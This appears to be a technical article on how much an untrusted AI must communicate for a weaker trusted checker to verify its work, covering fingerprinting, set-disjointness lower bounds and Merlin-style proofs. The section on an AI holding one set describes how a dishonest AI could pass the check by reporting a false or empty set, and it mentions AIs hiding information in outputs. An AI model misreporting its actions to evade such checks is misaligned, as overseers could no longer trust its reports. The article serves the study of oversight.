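# How much an untrusted AI must send for a trusted checker to verify its outputs

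## What is being checked, and who sends what to whom

Verification with limited communication is a topic in theoretical computer science. It concerns how many bits a powerful party and a weaker one must exchange before the weaker one can safely decide whether to believe the other's claim. Most of the theory comes from two older fields. Communication complexity, which Andrew Yao founded in 1979, counts the bits that separate parties must exchange to compute something that depends on what each of them holds. The theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and, independently, Babai began in 1985, studies how much a weak party can learn by questioning a strong one that may lie. Researchers now apply both to artificial intelligence, where people have to rely on systems whose work they cannot judge directly. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK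 government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among its open problems whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger, untrusted prover.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a typical case. A powerful AI system writes programs to a specification, using methods that are hard to follow. A weaker, trusted system has to judge whether the programs meet the specification, though it could not write them itself. Suppose also that a program is a million characters long, the trusted system is a small model on a separate machine, and the operators let only a few thousand bits pass between the two. The powerful system then cannot send the whole program, so it has to choose something shorter to send.

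Short messages are preferable for practical reasons, even where the channel could carry long ones. Sending messages takes time and money, especially when one AI has to satisfy many checkers. The checker, which is the weaker party, must also spend time reading whatever it receives. And each bit that an untrusted AI is free to choose gives it a little more room to influence the checker or hide something, which is why UK AISI worries about systems that choose, among equally plausible answers, the ones that carry concealed information.

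### Prover, verifier and their coins

The powerful party is the prover and the weak one is the verifier, or checker. A proof system gives each of them a procedure. The verifier's procedure may include coin tosses, and it ends in "accept" or "reject". It has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows its procedure, the verifier accepts with high probability.
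- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover sends.

Completeness concerns only the honest prover, while soundness covers all possible provers, including those that know the verifier's full procedure and have unlimited computing power. (If soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, the system is called an "argument", and it relies on cryptography.) In the usual definition, which Thaler (2023) follows in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, each condition may fail with probability at most 1/3. This figure is a convention, because repeating the protocol quickly reduces the probability of error. If an honest prover always succeeds, the verifier can run the protocol 13 times with fresh randomness and accept only if every run ends in "accept". The verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most (1/3)¹³,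 which is less than one in a million.

Different kinds of party can act as prover or verifier. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover is a server that runs a model and the verifier is the client who asked for the output. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who questions a language model. Soundness assumes that the verifier carries out its own procedure correctly, which people often fail to do. An earlier version of that work assumed an ideal verifier, but the 2026 version allows for the verifier's failures and bounds them separately.

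The prover and verifier may exchange one message or many. A round is one exchange back and forth, so five messages make three rounds, with the last incomplete. Thaler warns that many papers use "round" for a single message, so round counts from different papers may not be comparable. Several rounds can achieve more than a single round because the prover must commit to each answer without being able to predict the next question, and a lie that fits one question may not fit the next. A record of the conversation therefore may not convince an outsider, who cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance.

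Unpredictable questions need randomness, which the two fields describe in conflicting terms. In communication complexity, parties with shared randomness can all read the same coin tosses without communicating, while parties with private randomness toss their own coins and have to send whatever the others need to know about the results. In the literature on interactive proofs, public coins are visible to the prover as soon as the verifier tosses them, and private coins stay hidden from the prover. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that public coins suffice for any task that private coins can handle, with moderate extra work for the verifier. When the prover sees the coins matters more, because if it knows them before it writes the message they are meant to test, it can often tailor the message to pass.

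The communication cost of a protocol is the number of bits that the parties exchange in the worst case. Theorists usually state it as an order of growth in n, the length of the input. For large n, O(n) means at most some fixed multiple of n, Ω(n) means at least some fixed multiple of n, and Θ(n) means both. A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are hidden too. Because the notation hides constants, O(log n) could mean 50 bits or 500. The common orders still differ widely. When n is one million, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 20. Logarithms are to base 2 throughout.

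### Three places for the AI to stand

"An AI convinces a checker" can describe three different arrangements, and a bound that holds for one may be false for another.

The AI may hold one of the inputs. For example, the AI has a list of the files it changed, the checker has a list of files that nobody may touch, and the two must determine whether the lists overlap. The amount of communication is the total number of bits they send each other, in both directions. The standard theory of this arrangement assumes that both parties follow the protocol. If the AI misreports its list, it defeats the check, because the checker has no independent copy to compare with the report.

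Alternatively, two trusted parties each hold an input and the AI sees both. For example, two monitoring systems might each store half of the record of an AI's actions, while the AI knows the whole record. *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity* (Klauck, 2011) gives the formal version. Alice holds a string x and Bob holds a string y. Merlin, the untrusted prover, sees both strings and wants to convince Alice and Bob, who together form the verifier, that x and y stand in a certain relation. Merlin sends a proof, then Alice and Bob talk to each other, using random coin flips that Merlin had not seen when he wrote the proof, and accept or reject.

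Communication here means the length of the proof plus the length of the conversation between Alice and Bob. Klauck explains that the proof has to count because Merlin could otherwise give Alice a complete copy of Bob's string at no added length. Alice and Bob could check the copy against the original with a few bits, using the fingerprint method below, and Alice could then work out the answer alone, so every problem would appear to need almost no communication.

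In the remaining arrangement, the checker can look at any single position of a long output, but looking at them all would take too much work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies auditing in this setting. The owner of a model claims some statistic about it, such as its accuracy, and an auditor can run the model on individual inputs and score the results. Each input checked this way is a query, and queries are counted separately from the bits sent. A protocol can need few of one and many of the other. In the paper's baseline, a simple spot check, the auditor makes few queries but the owner sends a much larger number of scores. The guarantee is also weaker than in the other arrangements. A checker that reads a small part of the output will generally miss one wrong bit in a million, so it only has to reject outputs that are far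 from having the claimed property, meaning that a sizeable share of positions would have to change for the property to hold.

### Are two long strings equal?

The simplest problem in the field shows how much randomness can reduce communication. Alice and Bob each hold a string of one million bits and want to know whether the strings are identical. Alice's string might be the program an AI delivered, and Bob's the version a reviewer approved. For now, both are trustworthy and there is no prover.

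Without randomness, Alice and Bob can do essentially no better than sending the whole string. Suppose a protocol without randomness produced the same sequence of bits when both held x as when both held a different string y. It would also produce that sequence when Alice held x and Bob held y, because at each step Alice would see just what she saw when both held x, and Bob just what he saw when both held y. They would then declare two different strings equal. So each of the 2ⁿ possible strings needs its own sequence, and unequal pairs need at least one more. Distinguishing these 2ⁿ + 1 sequences takes at least n + 1 bits in the worst case. The Communication Complexity Group Project, a collection of formal definitions and theorems, gives n + 1 as the exact minimum, and *Equality Alone Does not Simulate Randomness* credits the lower bound to Yao's 1979 paper. With million-bit strings, Alice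 and Bob reach this minimum of 1,000,001 bits when Alice sends her whole string and Bob replies with the one-bit answer.

With randomness, 80 bits and a one-bit answer are enough, if Alice and Bob can live with a tiny chance of error. The method in Thaler goes as follows. They agree beforehand on a prime number p close to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) and do all arithmetic modulo p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. Alice treats her bits a₁, …, aₙ as the coefficients of a polynomial:

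A(X) = a₁ + a₂X + a₃X² + … + aₙXⁿ⁻¹

Bob makes a polynomial B(X) from his bits in the same way. Alice picks a random number r from the field, computes A(r), and sends Bob r and A(r), which take about 40 bits each. Bob computes B(r) and answers "equal" if it matches A(r). The value A(r) is a fingerprint of Alice's string. It stays short because the arithmetic keeps only remainders; in ordinary arithmetic, it could be longer than the string.

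If the strings are equal, Bob always answers correctly. If they differ, he errs only when Alice picks a point where A and B take the same value, so his chance of error depends on how many such points there are. These points are the roots of D(X) = A(X) − B(X). D is not the zero polynomial, since the strings differ, and its degree is at most n − 1.

A nonzero polynomial D of degree d over a field has at most d roots. If c is a root of D, then D(X) = (X − c)·E(X) for some polynomial E whose degree is one lower. In a field a product is zero only when one of its factors is, so every other root of D must be a root of E. We can split off at most d factors this way, because the degree then reaches zero and a nonzero constant has no roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, the roots of their difference.

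For Alice and Bob, this leaves at most 999,999 bad choices of r among about 1.1 trillion, so the error probability is at most about 0.9 in a million. The bound holds whether the strings differ in one bit or half a million, and even if an adversary picked them, because the only randomness is in Alice's choice of r.

Thaler gives a small example with p = 11 and strings of three numbers. The string (2, 1, 1) becomes 2 + X + X², and (2, 1, 0) becomes 2 + X.

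| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + r + r² | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 + r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The strings differ in one place out of three, but the rows differ in ten places out of eleven, because the difference between the rows is r², which is zero only when r is 0.

The number of bits sent grows very slowly with the length of the strings. For a billion bits instead of a million, a prime near 2⁵⁰ keeps the error the same, and the message grows from 80 bits to 100. The polynomial method is also close to the best possible when the parties have only private coins. Lalonde, Mande and de Wolf (2021) found a protocol that uses log(n/ε²) + 4 bits for error ε, which matches the best known lower bound up to small terms and is about 64 bits for a million-bit string and an error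 of one in a million. With shared randomness, the number of bits doesn't depend on the length of the strings. Both parties apply the same random hash function, Alice sends a 20-bit result, and Bob sends one bit back. The error is again about one in a million.

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob trust each other. If an untrusted AI takes Alice's place and has Bob's string, the check is worthless, because the AI can send B(r) even if its own string is different. The fingerprint can catch a cheat if the verifier keeps its random choices secret. Thaler gives the example of a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and keeps only a small secret summary. The summary can be a random point r and the value A(r), which together take 80 bits for a million-bit file. When the provider later returns the file, the business evaluates the returned version at r. The provider had to choose that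 version without knowing r, so an altered file passes with a probability of about one in a million.

The same fact about polynomials can test an answer that the verifier has never seen before. Suppose an AI receives two square matrices M and N, returns a matrix C, and claims that C is their product. Freivalds showed in 1977 how to check this without multiplying the matrices. In Thaler's version, the verifier waits for C, picks a random r, forms the column x = (1, r, r², …), and compares C·x with M·(N·x). Each entry of C·x is the fingerprint of one row of C, so if any row is wrong, the two sides differ with high probability. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for schoolbook matrix multiplication. This saves the verifier time but doesn't reduce communication, because the AI must still send all million entries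 of C.

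## Two private sets and no help from the AI

With fingerprints, Alice and Bob can tell whether their million-bit strings are equal by exchanging about 80 bits. The disjointness problem on strings of the same length takes hundreds of thousands of bits, even with randomness. In this problem, Alice has a subset S of the items numbered 1 to n, Bob has a subset T, and they must decide whether S and T have no item in common. Alice can write S as an n-bit string with a 1 at position i if she has item i, and Bob can do the same with T. The sets overlap exactly when both strings have a 1 at the same position.

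Suppose an archive contains a million records. An AI used some of them to write a long report, and a checker has a private list of records that nobody may use. The AI plays Alice and the checker plays Bob. We assume for now that the AI is honest and sees only its own set.

### Proving an overlap and proving its absence

If the sets overlap, a 20-bit message naming a shared item can prove it, because Alice and Bob can each look the item up in their own set. Finding the item is the hard part, so *The Story of Set Disjointness* (Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, 2010) describes the problem as "hard-to-find but easy-to-recognize".

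Disjointness has no such short proof. Suppose someone who sees both sets writes a message to convince Alice and Bob that the sets don't overlap, and each of them checks it against their own set without using randomness. The sets are disjoint in every pair (S, Sᶜ), where Alice holds S and Bob holds its complement, meaning all the items Alice lacks. There are 2ⁿ such pairs.

Could one message serve for two of these pairs, (S, Sᶜ) and (R, Rᶜ)? Alice would accept it when holding S or R, and Bob when holding Sᶜ or Rᶜ. They would therefore also accept it for the mixed pairs (S, Rᶜ) and (R, Sᶜ). But S and R differ, so one of them contains an item that the other lacks, and that item makes one of the mixed pairs overlap. With three items, let S = {1, 2} and R = {2, 3}. The complement of R is {1}, which shares item 1 with S. Alice and Bob would have accepted a false claim. So each of the 2ⁿ pairs needs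 its own message, and that takes n bits. (If Alice and Bob may toss coins after the helper has written the message, roughly √n bits are enough, as Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017), in *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P*, recall from earlier work.)

The same pairs determine how many bits Alice and Bob must exchange when they have neither a helper nor coins. As with equality, a conversation that occurs for both (S, Sᶜ) and (R, Rᶜ) must also occur for the mixed pairs. The complementary pairs therefore need 2ⁿ different conversations, and overlapping sets need at least one more, so Alice and Bob must exchange at least n + 1 bits. The protocol that achieves this minimum for equality works here too.

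### Why randomness saves so little

Without randomness, disjointness therefore requires exactly as much communication as equality. The fingerprint method doesn't work for disjointness, because it only tests whether two strings are the same, and S and T usually differ whether or not they overlap.

Sampling works if the overlap is large. If the sets share at least 1% of all items, Alice can send her bits for 500 random positions, and Bob will find a shared item with probability above 99%. But if they share a single item out of a million, a sample of that size has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it.

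Babai, Frankl and Simon showed in 1986 that a randomised protocol needs at least on the order of √n bits. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger raised this to Ω(n) in 1992, and Razborov simplified their argument the same year. He described a way of drawing S and T at random so that every protocol using too few bits fails. He splits the items at random into two equal blocks, one for Alice and one for Bob, with one item left over. He then adds the leftover item to both blocks and gives each party a random half of their enlarged block. Each party receives the leftover item with probability 1/2, so the sets share exactly one item in a quarter of cases and are otherwise disjoint. Neither party can tell from their own set which item was left over.

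Razborov proved that, with sets drawn this way, a conversation that occurs on many disjoint pairs also occurs on a fixed proportion of overlapping ones, unless its probability is about 2^(−δn) or less, for some small constant δ. A protocol that exchanges few bits has few possible conversations, so they cannot all be that rare, and the protocol will too often answer "disjoint" when the sets overlap.

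### What one item costs, and why the costs add up

A later proof by Bar-Yossef, Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar (2004), which Chattopadhyay and Pitassi explain in detail, counts the bits item by item. The proof uses the information cost of a protocol, which is the average number of bits that an eavesdropper who reads the whole conversation learns about the inputs. The eavesdropper cannot learn more bits than the conversation contains, so any lower bound on the information cost is also a lower bound on the communication.

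With a single item, Alice has a bit u, Bob has a bit v, and they want to know whether both are 1, which is the AND of the two bits. Suppose their conversation reveals almost nothing about u when v is 0, and almost nothing about v when u is 0. Then the conversations on inputs (0,0) and (1,0) must look almost alike, and so must those on (0,0) and (0,1). The conversations on (1,0) and (0,1) must therefore look almost alike too.

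What Alice sends depends only on her bit, her coins and the conversation so far, and the same is true of Bob. The probability of a complete conversation c is therefore a product aᵤ(c)·bᵥ(c), in which one factor depends on Alice's bit and the other on Bob's. This gives

p(c | 1,0) · p(c | 0,1) = a₁(c)·b₀(c)·a₀(c)·b₁(c) = p(c | 0,0) · p(c | 1,1)

Bar-Yossef and colleagues measured how different two distributions p and q are by the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 − Σ √(p(c)·q(c)). This distance depends only on the products p(c)·q(c), so the conversations on (1,0) and (0,1) are as far apart as those on (0,0) and (1,1). Alice and Bob have to give different answers for (0,0) and (1,1), so the conversations on those inputs must differ. The conversations on (1,0) and (0,1) must then differ too, which means they reveal something about the inputs. With an error of at most ε, the conversation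 reveals at least ¼(1 − 2√ε) bits on average, which is 0.2 bits when ε is 1%.

The argument extends from one item to n by drawing the items independently. For each item, a public coin flip determines whether Alice or Bob receives a 0, and the other party sets their bit with a private coin flip, so no item is in both sets. Because the items are independent, the information the conversation reveals about all of them together is at least the sum of what it reveals about each.

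Each term of that sum is at least as large as the minimum needed to compute the AND of two bits, because Alice and Bob can use any disjointness protocol to compute an AND. They put their bits u and v at position i and fill the other positions by the coin procedure, which they can do without communicating. They share none of the filler items, so their sets overlap exactly when u and v are both 1.

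A disjointness protocol with error ε therefore needs at least ¼(1 − 2√ε)·n bits. For a million items and an error of 1%, that is 200,000 bits. (Chattopadhyay and Pitassi print ½ in place of ¼, but the steps of the proof give ¼.) The bound holds even though the sets in this argument are always disjoint, because the protocol has to work on every input, including those with a single shared item, and the two parties can't tell in advance which kind they have.

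According to *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-Party, and multiparty settings* (2017), Braverman and colleagues showed in 2013 that the number of bits needed approaches about 0.4827n for large n as the allowed error shrinks to zero. Tossing coins therefore saves about half of the million bits, compared with nearly all of them for equality. Tolerating a small error saves little more. According to *Trading information complexity for error* (2016), an error of ε lowers the information complexity of an AND by an amount on the order of the binary entropy of ε, which is ε log(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log(1/(1 − ε)). For an error of one in a thousand, this is about 0.01 bits.

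Researchers often use the linear bound to rule out other kinds of protocol. Abboud and colleagues wanted two parties, who each know half of a solution to a logical formula, to write the two halves of a proof separately. A verifier could then check the solution by reading only a few bits of the proof. They credit Reingold with a short argument that this is impossible. Let the formula require, for each i, that item i is not in both S and T. If S is Alice's half of the solution and T is Bob's, the solution is valid exactly when the sets are disjoint. If such proofs existed, Alice and Bob could decide disjointness by sending each other only the few bits that the verifier would read, which contradicts the linear bound.

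### Small sets

The linear bound applies when the sets may contain a large share of all the items. If each set has only k items, parties with shared coins need to exchange a number of bits proportional to k, regardless of n, as Håstad and Wigderson (2007) showed in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness*. Parties with private coins need about log log n bits more.

In their protocol, Alice and Bob read the shared coins as a long list of random subsets of the n items, each containing any given item with probability 1/2. Alice looks for the first subset Z that contains all of S. A random subset does so with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so she searches about 2ᵏ of them and needs about k bits to tell Bob the position of Z. Bob then discards every item of T that is not in Z. He never discards a shared item, because Z contains all of S. If the sets are disjoint, he discards about half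 of his items.

Alice and Bob repeat this on the remaining items, and each time the party with the smaller set searches. If each step halves a set, the positions take roughly 3k bits in total. If more than three quarters of a set remains after a step, they conclude that the sets overlap. Once only a few items are left, they finish with a simpler protocol.

The same idea yields a fairly short proof of disjointness for small sets. A subset Z that contains all of S and nothing of T proves that S and T are disjoint. A random subset has this property with probability 2⁻²ᵏ, so about 2k bits are enough to point to one on the shared list. For a set and its complement, which have n items between them, the same reasoning gives n bits, in line with the bound above. To be certain of an overlap, however, Alice and Bob must identify a shared item, which for small sets adds on the order of log n bits.

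Håstad and Wigderson count only communication, not computation. For k = 100, no computer could search through the 2¹⁰⁰ subsets their protocol needs. In a cruder but practical method, Alice sends a random 20-bit hash of each of her 100 items, and Bob compares them with the hashes of his own 100. He never misses an overlap, but he raises a false alarm about 1% of the time, because there are 10,000 pairs to compare and two different items have the same hash with a probability of about one in a million. The message is 2,000 bits long, even if the items are file names with 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Sending such a list exactly would take about 25,000 bits.

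Often only one of the sets is small, a case that Chattopadhyay and Pitassi call lopsided. The party with the small set can then send all of it, which takes about 1,470 bits for 100 items out of a million.

### Sets drawn at random

The linear bound covers only the worst case, so ordinary inputs may need less communication. For example, if Alice and Bob each choose their set by tossing a fair coin for each of the n items, they can answer "overlap" without communicating, and they will be wrong with probability (3/4)ⁿ.

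Independent sets are harder to compare when they are sparse. Babai, Frankl and Simon obtained their √n bound from random sets of √n items each. With a million items, these are sets of 1,000, which share one item on average and are disjoint about 37% of the time. Much larger random sets almost certainly overlap, and smaller ones can be compared in few bits with Håstad and Wigderson's protocol. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck proved in 2015 that on the order of √n bits are enough whenever S and T are independent, however each is drawn. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof.

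They show that if two independent sets have a reasonable chance of being disjoint, there is a family of sets for Alice and another for Bob, each fairly likely to contain that person's set, such that every set in Alice's family is disjoint from every set in Bob's. The two families therefore have no items in common, so one of them uses at most half of all the items. Suppose it is Alice's. If her set is in the family, Alice and Bob can ignore every item the family doesn't use and start again on the rest. If not, Alice and Bob rule that family out and try the next one.

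More communication is needed when the sets are related. Hunter and colleagues measure this relation by mutual information, the average number of bits that one set reveals about the other. If the mutual information is at most m, O(√(n(m + 1)/ε)) bits are enough for a protocol that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This bound becomes about 100 times larger when m rises from 0 to 10,000, and it is linear in n again when m is close to n.

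Relying on these savings with an AI would be risky. An AI that avoids or seeks out records it believes to be forbidden produces a set that is correlated with the checker's list. The protocols also have to be designed for a known distribution. Unlike a randomised protocol, which errs only through unlucky coin tosses, they err on particular pairs of sets, so an AI that can choose its set may be able to pick one on which the protocol fails.

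### When the AI holds one of the sets

In the archive example, the AI holds the set of records it used and the checker holds the forbidden list. The linear bound applies even if the AI is honest, because it arises from what each party doesn't know about the other's set. A more capable AI wouldn't reduce the bound either, since it holds even if both parties have unlimited computing power. If both sets may be large, the AI and the checker must exchange at least 200,000 bits in total for an error of 1%, far more than a channel of a few thousand bits can carry.

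The operators need less communication if the report draws on only 100 records, because the AI can then list them in about 1,470 bits. If the checker's list is short, the checker can send that instead, but this reveals to the AI exactly what the checker is looking for. Alternatively, the operators can use sampling, which catches large overlaps but misses small ones.

All of this assumes that the AI runs the protocol on the set it really used. An AI that used forbidden records can instead run it on some other set S′ that is disjoint from T, such as the empty set. The checker then sees exactly what it would see from an honest AI that held S′, which completeness requires it to accept, so it accepts the dishonest AI just as readily. This is true of every protocol, whatever its length, including one in which the AI sends its complete list. The AI may not even need to know T, because it can leave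 out whichever records look sensitive. In a protocol with several messages, the checker's messages may help the AI decide which records to leave out.

Sending more bits does not solve this problem. The check is useful only if something fixes the AI's set before the exchange begins. The AI can commit to a set by sending a short cryptographic hash of it in advance, which prevents it from switching sets midway, but it can still commit to a false set. If the checker has seen the AI's true record and kept a secret fingerprint of it, as the business in Thaler's example does with its file, it can detect a false version, but the AI has to send the whole record again. Alternatively, a trusted system can log each record as the AI opens it. The log then takes Alice's place, so the AI can no longer misreport the set. The linear bound still applies to the log and the checker unless someone who sees both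 sets helps them.

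## One message from an AI that sees both sets

The AI can be this helper. It knows what is in the log because it opened the records, and it also knows the checker's set if the operators give it the forbidden list. The log plays Alice, the checker plays Bob, and the AI plays Merlin, the untrusted prover. Before Alice and Bob toss their coins and talk, Merlin sends Alice a single message to convince them both that S and T are disjoint.

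Klauck's *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* (2003) proved that the AI's message and the conversation together must take at least on the order of √n bits. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* (2008) showed that this bound cannot be raised to the order of n, by giving a protocol in which the AI and Bob each send Alice on the order of √n log n bits. *The layer complexity of Arthur-Merlin-like communication* (2018) describes the result as a surprise. Alice and Bob need on the order of n bits without help, so the natural guess had been that Klauck's bound could be raised to match.

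### One polynomial for the whole comparison

Alice and Bob write the n items into a grid with √n rows and √n columns, in an order they fixed beforehand, and number the rows from 0. As with fingerprints, they do all arithmetic modulo a prime p.

Alice and Bob first turn each column into a polynomial. For each row i, there is exactly one polynomial wᵢ(x) of degree √n − 1 that equals 1 at x = i and 0 at every other row number. With two rows, for example, w₀(x) = 1 − x and w₁(x) = x. Alice's polynomial for column j, Aⱼ(x), is the sum of wᵢ(x) over the rows i where she has the item in that column, so it equals 1 at those rows and 0 at the others. Bob makes polynomials Bⱼ(x) from his set in the same way.

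These polynomials also have values at numbers that aren't rows, such as x = 5,000 in a grid of 1,000 rows. Each such value depends on every item in the column, which makes it useful for a random test.

Multiplying Alice's polynomial by Bob's in each column and adding up the products gives

F(x) = A₁(x)·B₁(x) + A₂(x)·B₂(x) + … (over all √n columns)

When i is a row number, each product is 1 if Alice and Bob both have the item and 0 otherwise, so F(i) is the number of shared items in row i. If p is larger than √n, a nonzero count cannot wrap round to zero, so the sets are disjoint exactly when F is zero at every row. Each factor has degree at most √n − 1, so F has degree at most 2√n − 2 and is determined by 2√n − 1 coefficients. Neither Alice nor Bob can compute F alone, because each product has one factor from each of them, but the AI can because it sees both sets.

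The protocol has four steps:

1. The AI sends Alice the coefficients of a polynomial G of degree at most 2√n − 2 and claims that G is F.
2. Alice checks that G is zero at every row number.
3. Bob picks a random number r from 0 to p − 1 and sends Alice r together with B₁(r), B₂(r) and so on, one value for each column.
4. Alice computes F(r) = A₁(r)·B₁(r) + A₂(r)·B₂(r) + … and accepts if it equals G(r).

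If the sets are disjoint and the AI sends the true F, Alice always accepts. If the sets overlap, F is nonzero at some row, so sending F would fail step 2. Any G that passes step 2 must therefore differ from F, and two different polynomials of degree at most 2√n − 2 agree at no more than 2√n − 2 points. Alice wrongly accepts only if Bob picks one of those points, which happens with probability at most (2√n − 2)/p.

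This form of step 2 comes from Abboud and colleagues. In Aaronson and Wigderson's version, Alice instead adds up the values of G at all the rows to get the number of shared items. She needs a prime larger than n so that the total cannot wrap round, but the AI can then prove how large an overlap is as well as that there is none. If Bob tells Alice the size of his set, she can also calculate in how many positions their strings differ by adding the two set sizes and subtracting twice the number of shared items. *Arthur-Merlin Streaming Complexity* (2013) adapts the protocol to a problem of this kind, in which Alice and Bob estimate the number of differing positions.

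### Four items by hand

With four items, the grid has two rows and two columns, and the arithmetic is easy to follow modulo 11.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | item 1 | item 2 |
| Row 1 | item 3 | item 4 |

Suppose Alice has {1, 4} and Bob has {2, 3}. In column 1, Alice has the item in row 0, so A₁(x) = 1 − x. In column 2, she has the item in row 1, so A₂(x) = x. Bob's items are in the opposite corners, which gives B₁(x) = x and B₂(x) = 1 − x. The sum is

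F(x) = (1 − x)·x + x·(1 − x) = 2x(1 − x)

This polynomial is zero at both rows, as it should be for disjoint sets. The AI sends it, and it passes step 2. Suppose Bob picks r = 3. He sends Alice 3 together with B₁(3) = 3 and B₂(3) = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Alice's values are A₁(3) = 9 and A₂(3) = 3, so she computes 9·3 + 3·9 = 54, which is 10 modulo 11. The AI's polynomial gives 2·3·(−2) = −12, which is also 10 modulo 11, so Alice accepts.

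Now let Bob have {2, 4} instead, so that the sets share item 4. Bob has nothing in column 1 and both items in column 2, so B₁(x) = 0 and B₂(x) = 1. The true sum is F(x) = x. It equals 1 at row 1, where the shared item is. An AI that wants to hide the overlap cannot send x, because Alice would see the 1. Suppose it sends 2x(1 − x) again:

| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
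| True sum, r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| AI's claim, 2r(1 − r) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

The rows of the table agree only at r = 0 and r = 6, so the AI's lie goes undetected at 2 of the 11 points. No other lie would go undetected at more points, because the only polynomials of degree at most 2 that are zero at both rows (x = 0 and x = 1) are the multiples c·x(1 − x), each of which equals x at 0 and at most one other point.

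### A million items

For a million items, the grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A convenient prime is 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, because every number then fits into 31 bits. The AI sends 1,999 coefficients, or about 62,000 bits. Bob sends r and 1,000 values, or about 31,000 bits. An AI that lies about an overlap goes undetected with probability at most 1,998 in 2.1 billion, just under one in a million. The total of 93,000 bits is less than half of the 200,000 that Alice and Bob would need at least without the AI.

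The AI can also halve its message. A polynomial that is zero at all 1,000 rows must be a multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 999), which Alice can write down herself, so the AI only has to send the other factor. That factor has 999 coefficients and takes about 31,000 bits. Step 2 is then unnecessary, because multiplying the two factors gives Alice a polynomial that is zero at every row, whatever the AI sends.

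Unlike Håstad and Wigderson's protocol for small sets, this one is practical to run. To find the values of their polynomials at r, Alice and Bob each compute the 1,000 numbers wᵢ(r) once and then do at most a million additions. The AI does more work, but it can find F with a few billion additions.

If an error of one in a million is too high, Bob can pick a second random point and send another 31,000 bits, which brings the error below one in a trillion. The AI doesn't have to send anything more, because the same proof works for every repetition of the test, as Klauck points out for one-message proofs in general.

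The AI has almost no freedom in what it writes. Abboud and colleagues note that for disjoint sets there is exactly one message that Alice is certain to accept. She rejects any other polynomial with the same high probability as before, even when the sets are disjoint. The AI therefore cannot use the 62,000 bits to carry hidden information past the check, although its choice of which records to open does affect the message.

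The same strictness can lead Alice to reject an honest AI. If the log contains one record that the AI has forgotten it opened, and the checker's list has something in that record's column, the AI's polynomial will be wrong and Alice will almost certainly reject it. So a rejection doesn't prove that the sets overlap. The operators can ask the AI either to prove that the sets are disjoint or to name a record they share, and treat anything else as a failure of the AI.

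The AI can only do this if it knows the whole forbidden list. An AI that is supposed to avoid those records may need the list anyway. But if the list contains decoys, placed in the archive to see whether the AI will touch them, showing the AI the list would spoil the test.

### A shorter message from the AI and a longer one from Bob

The grid doesn't have to be square. Abboud and colleagues use T columns and n/T rows. The AI's polynomial then has about 2n/T coefficients and Bob sends about T values, so the AI sends O(n log n / T) bits and Bob O(T log n). For a million items and the same 31-bit prime, this gives:

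| Columns | Rows | Bits from the AI | Bits from Bob | Highest chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 620,000 | 3,100 | 9 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 62,000 | 31,000 | 0.9 in a million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6,200 | 310,000 | 0.09 in a million |

This matters when the two channels differ in capacity or in risk. If the operators allow only a few thousand bits to leave the AI, they can choose 10,000 columns. The AI then sends 6,200 bits, or about 3,100 if it leaves out the factor that Alice already knows. The log and the checker must exchange 310,000 bits, but both are trusted, so the operators may be able to give them a fast link. Using more than about 32,000 columns has little point, because Bob's message would then be longer than a million bits, and he could send Alice his whole set instead.

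The factor log n appears in these formulas because a polynomial needs a separate number x for every point at which it might be tested. More rows therefore require a larger prime, and every value takes more bits. *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Rubinstein, 2018) replaces the polynomials with algebraic-geometry codes. These keep the properties the protocol needs, since each column's encoding still contains its original zeros and ones, and Alice and Bob can still multiply encodings and add up the products. But the number system no longer has to grow with the number of rows and only has to be large enough that a count of up to T shared items does not wrap round to zero. The AI then sends O(n log T / T) bits, and Bob sends O(T log T).

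This helps most when there are few columns. Bob's message can then stay the same length as n grows, which Rubinstein needed for a result about search algorithms. For a square grid, log T is half of log n, so the saving is at most a constant factor. The codes also detect false claims less reliably than polynomials over a large field. Rubinstein guarantees only a 10% chance that a random position exposes a false claim, so reducing the chance of missing it to one in a million would take about 130 positions. For a million items in a square grid, the polynomials require less communication.

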